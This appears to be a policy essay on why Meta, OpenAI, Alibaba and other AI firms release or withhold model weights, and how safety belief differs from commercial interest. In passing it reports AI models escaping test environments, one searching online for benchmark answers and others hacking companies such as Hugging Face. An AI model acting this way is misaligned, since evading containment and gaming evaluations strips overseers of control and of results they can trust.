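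Meta's competitive rank is the explanation that best fits its sequence of decisions. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, which trailed the leading models, but withheld those of Muse Spark, which brought the company much closer to the front. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could download, moved ahead of Meta's model. Two weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, Meta promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2.

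In October, Muse Spark Open, the model Meta published, was about level with other open models, so customers could roughly match it for free. Riley reports that in Meta's own tests it beat all its listed rivals at choosing and using software tools, but three Chinese open models did better on a coding test, on which K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Meta sold Muse Wonder, which customers could not match for free. Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 in November, 12 points above the best model with public weights in late October.

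The rank theory does not fully explain two of Meta's decisions. Muse Spark was weak at coding, so it is doubtful that it was clearly better than every open model in April, and the theory did not firmly predict that Meta would close it. Zuckerberg had also promised open Muse models in April, three months before K3, so K3 may have hastened Meta's return to open weights without causing it.

API income does not explain the order of Meta's decisions. Meta began selling Muse Spark in July, which should have made it more reluctant to release the model's weights, but in August it promised to release them. The theory fits October better, when Meta had a premium product to protect and kept it closed. One could also argue that Meta closed Muse Spark in April because it already planned to sell it, and the private API preview from that time is some evidence for this.

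Meta's prices suggest that API revenue mattered less to it in August than attracting customers and collecting data. Willison (2026) lists the standard price of Muse Spark 1.2 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products paid $0.10 and $0.20, so Meta was willing to give up more than 90% of the price for the data. A company doesn't receive such data when people download its model and run it themselves, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the model closed even when API income is small.

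Cost is a plausible reason for charging more customers. PPC Land reports that Meta's capital spending rose from $17.01 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $31.08 billion a year later, leaving only $784 million in free cash flow. But Meta was under the same pressure in August, when it went back to publishing weights, so high costs can explain why it wanted new income from AI but not why it reversed course twice.

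Chinese competition is a weak explanation for Meta's release decisions because it can explain both why the company would stop publishing model weights and why it would start again. One reason to stop was that Chinese developers had built on Llama, which reportedly worried Meta employees. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, which would justify publishing again. Both concerns may have been real, but an observer who mentions only the convenient one each time can use Chinese competition to explain any release decision.

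New leadership explains Meta's first reversal better than its second. Wang arrived before Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, but he was still in charge when the company published Muse Spark Open.

Some of Meta's choices are consistent with safety concerns. The company added safeguards before publishing Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for releasing models, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Because he has voting control of the company, this was a real concession if the directors use that power. But if Meta closed Muse Spark in April mainly because of growing danger, August was an odd time to return to open weights. The newer model was stronger, and Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked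 another company. Meta could reply that its own release would add less danger after K3. The hosting rule in the licence has no obvious safety purpose, since it concerns who earns money from the model.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI first withheld a model before it had anything to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model.

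Over the same months, OpenAI became more commercial. It created a profit-making arm in March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. A prediction based on its income would therefore have been wrong about GPT-2. Marginal risk explains the release better, because withholding the model achieved less once other people had copied it.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API but did not release its weights. It gave three reasons: revenue would pay for its research, few customers could run such a large model, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service. The first is the commercial explanation, stated by OpenAI itself. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing both competition and safety. In these years OpenAI released the weights of other kinds of models, including the speech recognizer Whisper, but not those of any large language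 model.

OpenAI kept that policy longer than its commercial interest required. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was clearly better than the original GPT-3, so OpenAI could then have published GPT-3's weights without losing many customers. It did not, and the theory of rank does not explain why.

OpenAI changed course after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the top priority. OpenAI announced plans for an open model in March and postponed it twice, the second time to do more safety testing. It published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version under Apache 2.0 on August 5.

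OpenAI said it wanted to help people who could not afford closed models and to spread AI built in the United States. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could already do.

Most of OpenAI's income still came from subscriptions and its API, so a change in income did not cause it to release gpt-oss-120b. But its choice of model protected that income. OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b as close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. Meta's timing was nearly the same in 2026, when it published Muse Spark three days after it began selling Muse Wonder.

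In October 2026, OpenAI's best general open-weight model was still gpt-oss-120b, which was far behind GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier it had published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that checks whether text breaks rules chosen by the user. K3 had been free since July 2026, so OpenAI could have published a model of similar quality without losing many sales. It signed the industry letter that July but released no such model in the following three months.

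OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may also have limited what it could publish. When the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, they said OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. The wording suggests that OpenAI had needed permission before, or at least that its rights had been unclear. A prediction based only on income and benchmark scores would not have accounted for this possible limit.

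### Alibaba's open models and Qwen4-Max

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, and claimed that the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. The decision looked like a reversal, because Alibaba had become one of the most important publishers of open models.

Alibaba changed course less than it seemed to. It published its first Qwen model in August 2023 and has sold closed models under the name Max since early 2024, but whether its best model was open has varied. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025. That April it published its entire new Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0, including a flagship with 235 billion weights, and in September it launched the larger Qwen3-Max as a closed model. It continued to publish other models in 2026, and Riley lists Qwen3.8 among the open models that outscored Muse Spark Open at coding.

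Alibaba earns most of its revenue from online shopping, and its cloud division brought in about 12% in the year to March 2025. Its executives have said that open models create demand for cloud computing, but some of that demand goes to competitors. Amazon, for example, began offering Qwen3 models to its cloud customers in September 2025, and the Apache licence did not require it to pay Alibaba. A closed Max model brings customers to Alibaba's cloud or to partners it has chosen.

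As with Amazon, Alibaba's income alone therefore did not clearly predict whether it would publish the weights of its best model. A hosting rule like Moonshot's would have let Alibaba publish Qwen4-Max and still charge competing clouds, so fear of competing hosts does not fully explain why it kept the weights private. Alibaba would still have lost customers that can run a large model on their own machines.

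Amazon is a good comparison for Alibaba because it also combines a large shopping business with a cloud division. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and Amazon published those of Ergo within about three weeks of each other. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max was close to the best closed models. Ergo trailed the best open model on most public tests. The difference in rank predicts what each company did, whereas the simple rule that Chinese firms publish weights and American firms withhold them predicts the opposite. However, the comparison depends partly on Alibaba's own claim about its model, and a company that wants to charge for a model has reason to praise it.

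### Explanations that fit too easily

The table shows which way each theory pointed before the main changes. "Unclear" means that the theory allowed either choice.

| Change | What had altered | Reason the firm gave | Income | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta closes Muse Spark, April 2026 | Llama 4 had disappointed; a new group had nearly caught up with the leaders | In 2025, care about the risks of powerful AI | Unclear, since paid access came later | Probably right |
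| Meta returns to open weights, August to October 2026 | It had begun selling access; K3 had overtaken it | A balance of power needs widely available AI | Wrong | Right |
| Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, October 2026 | It was seeking subscription income | Security and performance | Right | Right |
| OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2, November 2019 | It had taken outside investment; others had copied the model | No strong evidence of misuse | Wrong | Right |
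| OpenAI sells GPT-3 through an API, June 2020 | It had a profit-making arm | Funding, model size, control of misuse | Right | Right |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | DeepSeek had published R1 | Wider access, American leadership | Wrong | Right |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | By its own account, it had caught up with the leaders | – | Unclear | Right, if its claim is accurate |

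Rank appears to explain these changes much better than income, but the comparison is unfair. The rank theory is consistent with a leader publishing a model no better than existing open ones, and also with a leader publishing nothing. It therefore fits both the years from 2020 to 2025, when OpenAI released no open language models, and the release of gpt-oss, but it cannot predict when a firm will change course. The seven changes are also not independent, because three firms made them in response to many of the same competitors.

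Commentators have offered other explanations for Meta's return to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed it to the rising cost of inference and business customers' wish to control their models. That may be right, but the same rise in costs could also have explained a decision to stay closed, since a company that pays more to run its models has more reason to charge for them. Ars Technica described the return as another reboot of a struggling strategy, which is fair but would fit almost any change Meta made.

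One way to test an explanation of one reversal is to apply it to the other. For Meta, advertising and capital spending fail this test, and new leadership explains only the first change. Rank explains both changes, with some doubt about April. Evidence from before the decision, such as Meta's private API preview, is also preferable to reasons that executives or analysts gave afterwards.

Meta's decision on whether to publish Muse Wonder's weights can test predictions made in advance. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, scored two points above Wonder on Artificial Analysis' index. If rank matters most to Meta, it is likely to become willing to publish Wonder's weights, as it did with Muse Spark after K3. If subscription income matters more, Meta is likely to keep Wonder closed even after several free models have passed it.

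## Telling safety beliefs apart from commercial interest

Even an accurate forecast of Meta's next release would not reveal what Zuckerberg believes about safety. A firm that sells closed models may warn about open ones because it fears misuse or because it fears losing customers, and it could use the same words in either case. A chip maker's praise of open models is equally ambiguous. Jensen Huang gave both commercial and safety reasons when he defended Chinese models in his July 2026 interview with Axios. He expected free AI to increase chip sales, and he thought that a world relying on one model would have "one single point of attack". He could sincerely believe both claims, and both could be true.

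### Why income cannot settle motive

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a closed developer's leaders are equally likely to be worried about open models or merely protecting their sales. If both kinds of leader would issue a public warning 90% of the time, a warning doesn't change the odds. Suppose also that worried leaders would accept a large loss for the sake of safety 60% of the time, and the others only 10%. If the firm accepts the loss, the probability that its leaders are worried rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

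A firm's behaviour can help to separate safety beliefs from commercial interest only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. A strong correlation between income and position therefore makes motives harder to identify, because it leaves few cases in which belief and interest would have led a firm to do different things.

Commercial interest can also produce sincere beliefs about safety. People who spend years selling a closed model see its monitoring catch real abuse and may come to overrate monitoring. People who sell chips meet many customers who do useful work with open models and few who misuse them.

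A firm's motive also doesn't determine whether its argument is sound. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks, an investor, may have commercial interests of his own. But mandatory testing could still be good policy even if he were right about Anthropic. Restricting open models could likewise be a mistake even if Nvidia cared only about sales. Anyone can check that a developer cannot recall published weights, or that outsiders can study a model more closely when they have its weights.

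A firm's motives matter more when it asks people to rely on claims they can't check. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI judged that the model added little danger. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI made this judgement under its own framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. In such cases, a firm's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent check, but not evidence that its conclusion is false.

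Four tests can help to separate belief from interest.

| Test | Result that suggests belief | Result that suggests interest |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | Leaders held the view before they could profit from it | The view appeared along with the income |
| Has the firm accepted a cost? | It gave up money or influence for the view | It acted on the view only where doing so also paid |
| Do firms with similar income differ? | They take different positions | They take the same position |
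| Do people with no such income also divide? | Some of them hold the view too | Almost nobody without a stake holds it |

None of these results is conclusive. For example, two firms with similar income may differ for commercial reasons that outsiders have missed, and the last test shows only that a person could hold the view without being paid to.

### Founders who chose their business

According to the theory of complementary goods, a firm's source of income determines its position, but its position can also determine its source of income. Anthropic's founders were engineers who left OpenAI over ethical and safety concerns, according to Contrary Research's *Anthropic*. Founders with such concerns have a reason to sell access through an API, which lets them watch for abuse and withdraw a model. A few years later, their company depends on closed models and warns about open ones. Its position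 matches its income, as the theory predicts, even though the founders' beliefs produced both.

Anthropic's legal structure gives this account some support. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. The founders' own company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The founders have therefore kept the power to put their beliefs ahead of profit, but the legal structure doesn't show whether they use it.

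Believers in openness have built organizations too. Volunteers started EleutherAI in 2020 to make an open counterpart to GPT-3, with no plan to sell it. Hugging Face began with a chatbot app and became a host for models after programmers adopted the code it had published, so its income resulted from its openness. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Meta's first LLaMA model, and they promised open models when they started the company in 2023.

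Reverse causation, in which a firm's views on open weights shape its business model, can't explain every case. Nvidia had sold chips for decades before anyone argued about language model weights, and a belief in open models was not why Zuckerberg chose advertising. Reverse causation is most plausible for young companies whose founders chose what to sell after this debate had begun.

If a firm's position on open weights rests on a founder's belief rather than commercial interest, it should stay the same when the firm's circumstances change. Mistral's position changed, becoming more open as the firm fell behind. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, but it has always sold the same kind of product and stayed among the leaders, so we can't tell from its record whether belief or interest explains its position.

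### Which came first

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that he had held his views on AI's dangers "consistently for many years". His record gives this some support. He was a senior researcher at OpenAI and co-authored the GPT-2 paper in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full model and had no product to protect. Anthropic's commercial interest is mostly recent. Its 2023 revenue was $41 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's S-1 filing.

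The GPT-2 case is limited evidence because OpenAI was about to create its profit-making arm, and its leaders may already have been thinking about what they could sell. The fear at the time was also about spam, whereas Amodei now worries about engineered pandemics. His demand for action against distillation cannot predate Anthropic's commercial interest, because nobody could copy Claude before it existed.

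Zuckerberg's dislike of depending on other companies' platforms, one of his stated reasons for publishing Llama, also predates Meta's open models. He had particular reason to resent Apple, because Meta expected Apple's 2021 privacy changes to reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion. The dislike seems real, but it is a commercial motive rather than a belief about safety. It explains why Meta would build its own model, but it is a weaker explanation for giving one away. Zuckerberg justified the release by arguing that Llama would fall behind closed models unless outsiders built tools around it.

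Huang does worse on this test because Nvidia has long kept CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips, proprietary. He could still sincerely think that open models are safer, since the safety case for inspecting a model need not apply to programming tools. But a wish for cheap complements easily explains why a company would want open models and a closed CUDA, which a general belief in openness can't explain.

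### What each side has given up

Anthropic has never had to give up revenue to be cautious about open weights, so it is hard for the company to prove that its caution is sincere. The best evidence comes from its conduct on related issues. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights non-profit, argued in a legal brief that this was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to allow such uses. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of a powerful customer. But that principle concerned how the military could use a closed model, and someone could hold it while opposing open weights purely to protect sales.

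Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is better evidence of sincere belief, since a ban would have helped his company, Anthropic. So is Anthropic's support for state rules that would bind its own models. But in both cases, Anthropic may have gained enough goodwill to make up for the commercial loss.

Mowshowitz draws a less flattering conclusion about Anthropic from the filing for its share sale. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. Executives who want to sell shares have a reason to make their company sound ordinary, and a careful developer that slowed down alone might let a careless one take the lead. Still, a firm that accepts limits only when its competitors do is offering to give up much less than one that would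 accept them alone.

Among firms that release open weights, Moonshot has accepted a measurable loss by removing material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

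Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. A security firm would prefer the first version, so Moonshot made its product less attractive to some customers, including those who wanted to defend their own systems.

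Moonshot sacrificed little by cutting the model's hacking skills, and the cut reduced the danger only slightly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This marginal-risk standard would let Moonshot publish models that are increasingly capable of hacking, as long as others had reached the same capability first.

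Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it of copying Anthropic's model, and in August K3 had escaped from a test environment and searched online for a benchmark's answers. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have removed the data before then, since the finished model was ready days later, but it may have known that rules were coming. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from concern about victims and how much from concern about regulators.

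Huang took some risk by defending Chinese models against two of Nvidia's large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and against Trump administration officials, whose export rules affect what Nvidia can sell. But nothing he asked for would have reduced demand for chips. He urged that Anthropic offer Claude Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model, to everyone as a service. Mythos would still be closed, so he was arguing for wide access more than for open weights, and wider access to any model uses more chips.

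### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, but they took opposite sides on AI bills in three states and talk about danger at very different rates. This suggests that selling closed models doesn't by itself determine a firm's views on risk. The Financial Times analyzed official statements, social media posts and articles that each company or its chief executive had written in 2026. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's and Amodei's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

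The count is good evidence that the companies present themselves differently, but much weaker evidence of what their leaders believe. It combines references to danger and regulation, so either a warning about a virus or a complaint about a bad law could add to the total. Anthropic also spent part of the period in public disputes with the government, which gave it more restrictions to write about. The analysis appeared in June, before the July argument over open weights, and by design excluded private conversations such as OpenAI's warnings to officials about open models.

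A company can also warn about danger as a form of advertising, since calling a model too powerful to release freely tells customers that it is powerful. EFF, which sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, wrote that the company had itself contributed to public anxiety about Mythos. Some critics blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June order that barred foreigners from its newest models. If they were right, the warnings badly hurt Anthropic's business, but that harm would be stronger evidence that the warnings were sincere if Anthropic had expected it.

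How much a company talks about risk also doesn't measure what it does about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it tested its models more broadly and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute campaigns for stronger AI rules, so it had no obvious reason to favour the company that talks less about them.

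Anthropic and OpenAI also earn their revenue differently. Huxiu reports that about 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage. OpenAI has relied more on ChatGPT subscriptions. Customers who pay by usage can leave quickly, while subscribers with months of saved conversations may not bother to switch. Anthropic therefore has more reason to fear a good free model. Competition may have begun to affect it last summer, when the Financial Times reported that its best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. But *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) also cites that report for a rise in Anthropic's annualized revenue from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

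This difference could explain why Anthropic worries more about open competitors, but not why it also supports expensive outside evaluations of its own models, which would do little to keep pay-by-use customers from leaving. Differences in the leaders' beliefs explain both positions more simply, though Anthropic could also be trying to win customers through a reputation for safety.

Opinions also differ inside the companies. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for tools to slow AI development. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, days after their employers had backed the open-weights letter. The petition concerned AI that automates AI research rather than open weights, so the signatures don't contradict the letter. But they show that an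 employer's position doesn't reliably indicate what its researchers fear.

Firms that publish their models also vary in how careful they are. Moonshot and DeepSeek both sell access to models whose weights they give away, but the hacking test suggests they did not limit dangerous skills equally. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral publish their best models, while xAI keeps its best one closed, so neither business model guarantees much care.

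### People with no models or chips to sell

People who earn no money from open or closed models also disagree about open weights. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, two non-profits that signed the July letter, promoted open software long before chatbots existed.

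Many of these people want neither a ban on open weights nor complete freedom to publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, says these models enable research and widen access but concludes that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. Transformer similarly describes open models as valuable but warns that their dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. Few companies have much commercial reason to argue for this middle position, but people also reach it without one.

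People can fear AI without fearing open weights. In a reply to Amodei, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, says he thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he ranks open models as the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff are testing a model more powerful than they realize. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with the wrong goals could leak it. He argues that open models are released after testing and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time. He adds that volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all the security flaws in it if AI developers reserve the best models for approved partners.

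His argument about accidents inside laboratories is strong, because OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. His argument about timing is weaker. A developer that serves a model through an API can block dangerous requests, so a year of safe API use doesn't show that the model will be safe once people can remove its safeguards. One of the two outcomes he fears most is a few individuals releasing a deadly virus, and wide access to a capable model would make that easier. He accepts that developers could leave the relevant biology out of the training data, as Amodei had suggested, but that protects people only if every developer with a sufficiently capable model does it.

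Sanfilippo and Amodei disagree more about who is most likely to cause harm with AI than about how dangerous it could become. Sanfilippo wants an international safety organization, rather than a few unelected chief executives, to judge whether models are safe. Amodei wants mandatory testing that includes China. Sanfilippo is a programmer who defends open weights and Amodei is an executive who sells closed models, but both want someone other than the developer to have a say before a dangerous model is released.

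People with no models to sell are not necessarily fully independent. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round. The Linux Foundation collects membership fees from companies that include Microsoft and Meta, and Mozilla gets most of its revenue from a search deal with Google. Government testing bodies may gain staff and influence when politicians take AI's dangers seriously. These ties are weaker than a direct interest in model prices, but an observer who discounts Anthropic's warnings or Nvidia's reassurances because of money should also check who funds the people cited instead.

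## What the pattern means for coalitions on AI safety policy

People who want a law on AI safety need allies, and the richest are often firms that would profit from the law. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle (1983), explains how such alliances work. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and attacked the costly ones. Some companies were afraid he would succeed, though he had expected them to thank him.

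His example was laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could share some of their profits with helpful politicians. Officials also liked the law because it was easy to administer.

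In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They would not have supported a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, for instance, because they wanted less competition, not less demand. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which made new coal-fired power plants install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power companies could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying cleaner coal from western mines. Yandle's warning signs include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and rules that treat newcomers more harshly than established firms.

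The theory explains why a rule passes, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. A Sunday closing law could enrich bootleggers and still reduce drunkenness.

Both sides of the open-weights dispute have what Yandle called Baptists and bootleggers, people who support a policy on principle and firms that would profit from it. Safety researchers who fear irreversible releases have potential allies in closed developers, and the researchers and non-profits who value openness have them in Nvidia, cloud providers and companies that build on free models. Yandle wrote about regulation, but firms can also profit from blocking a rule or winning a subsidy. The signatories of the July 2026 letter asked for public investment in computing power for researchers, and much of that money would presumably be spent on chips.

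*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by another regulatory economist, says that which moral argument succeeds also depends on who governs. In Washington in 2026, the successful argument was competition with China. Anthropic used it to defend chip controls, and Nvidia's allies used it to defend American open models.

### Who gains from each policy

The table covers five policies that people often discuss together as measures against open models or Chinese AI.

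| Policy | Who gains commercially | Who else supports it | Main firms' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Closed developers, American publishers of open models | Lawmakers who fear dependence on China | Anthropic and the letter's signatories oppose a broad ban; OpenAI proposed narrower bans in 2025 |
| Testing of all capable models before release | Closed developers, compared with open ones; firms that already test thoroughly | AI safety groups | Anthropic wants it to be mandatory; OpenAI wants a national framework; the letter's signatories oppose "premature" limits |
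| Limits on distillation | Closed developers | Security agencies | Anthropic and OpenAI want action; Meta opposes limits |
| Chip export controls | American developers that compete with Chinese ones | Lawmakers who fear China's military | Anthropic supports them; Nvidia opposes them |
| Developer liability for modified copies | Closed developers | AI safety groups | Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support; Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed it |

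Closed developers gain something from every policy in the table, which helps explain why critics suspect their motives whenever they mention safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not support all of these policies, and their allies change from one policy to the next.

### A ban on Chinese open models

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would remove the strongest free competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also help American companies that publish weights, because their models would become the best free ones that Americans could legally use. It would hurt companies that build products on cheap Chinese models, and probably the cloud providers and chip makers that serve them.

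Accounts differ on what the closed developers wanted. The Decoder, summarizing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. Both accounts could be true if the restrictions concerned chips and distillation, though The Decoder didn't specify them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

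In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, officials discussed barring American cloud providers from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. After the industry protested, the officials turned to making American models more competitive.

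*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor blacklisted more developers over distillation. Blacklisting might not have stopped Americans from using the models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in even though Z.ai was already on the Entity List.

Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. A defence law for 2026 already restricts DeepSeek's models (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The Senate's proposed law for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop all federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Zhou expects such rules to make companies that sell to the government more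 cautious about Chinese models in general.

The Senate text also covers "derivative models", including those fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from a restricted one. Hugging Face used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 from Nvidia, according to Brookings. The Pentagon would therefore apparently have to avoid an Nvidia release because of where the original model came from.

On November 20 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that American phone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They argued that models would be harder to remove, because users can rename and adapt them and build them into other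 products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The committees' best evidence concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have had a commercial reason to report this, but NIST, a government body, also judged Z.ai's model the most capable open model at cyber tasks. However, open weights from any country carry this danger, and barring federal contractors from using the model would not keep it from criminals.

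Their evidence of a Chinese plan to create dependence is more mixed. They cite researchers at a state academy who described binding foreign users to Chinese technology. They also see a sign that China has begun to profit from that dependence in new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate. But Amazon and Meta have adopted nearly the same terms, and ordinary commercial interest explains all of these licences well enough.

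The committees also called for an American open-weight initiative. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. This policy could split the companies that signed the July letter. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in the American open-weight developer Reflection AI, would gain from support for American models. A company that only wants the cheapest good model would gain much less if the government discouraged the use of Chinese ones.

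### Testing before release

Safety groups want the government to test capable models because a developer may miss a danger or hide it. Anthropic has gone further than its competitors by proposing a regulator modelled on the one for aviation, according to Axios. Testing all models would probably favour closed developers.

In August the administration chose almost the opposite, agreeing on a voluntary pre-release review that covers only closed models (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). According to Axios, the unpublished framework expressly avoids restricting open models that developers have already released. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

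The result is odd from a safety perspective, because a mistake about an open model is harder to undo than one about a closed model. But officials had a practical reason for it, since a voluntary review needs cooperative companies and Chinese developers had little reason to seek Washington's approval. Officials could still have invited Meta and Nvidia to submit their open models before release.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends basing rules on capability and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. That approach would close the gap in the August framework. It would also split the existing alliances, since Anthropic agrees with it and many July signatories would have to decide whether testing counts as a "premature" restriction.

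### Limits on distillation

Distillation is the policy issue on which Anthropic and OpenAI agree most, and the one where their commercial interest is most obvious. The fullest official accusation against Chinese developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, partly through proxies that hid who was sending the requests.

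The agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, as do the signatories of the July letter, which Willison noted with some surprise. Both sides therefore agree that distillation can be legitimate and copying can be unlawful, but they disagree about how broad a rule should be, which is the kind of detail Yandle would tell an observer to watch. A rule against fake accounts and proxies would mainly affect the companies that use them, while a rule against any model trained on another's outputs could also catch academic researchers and American start-ups.

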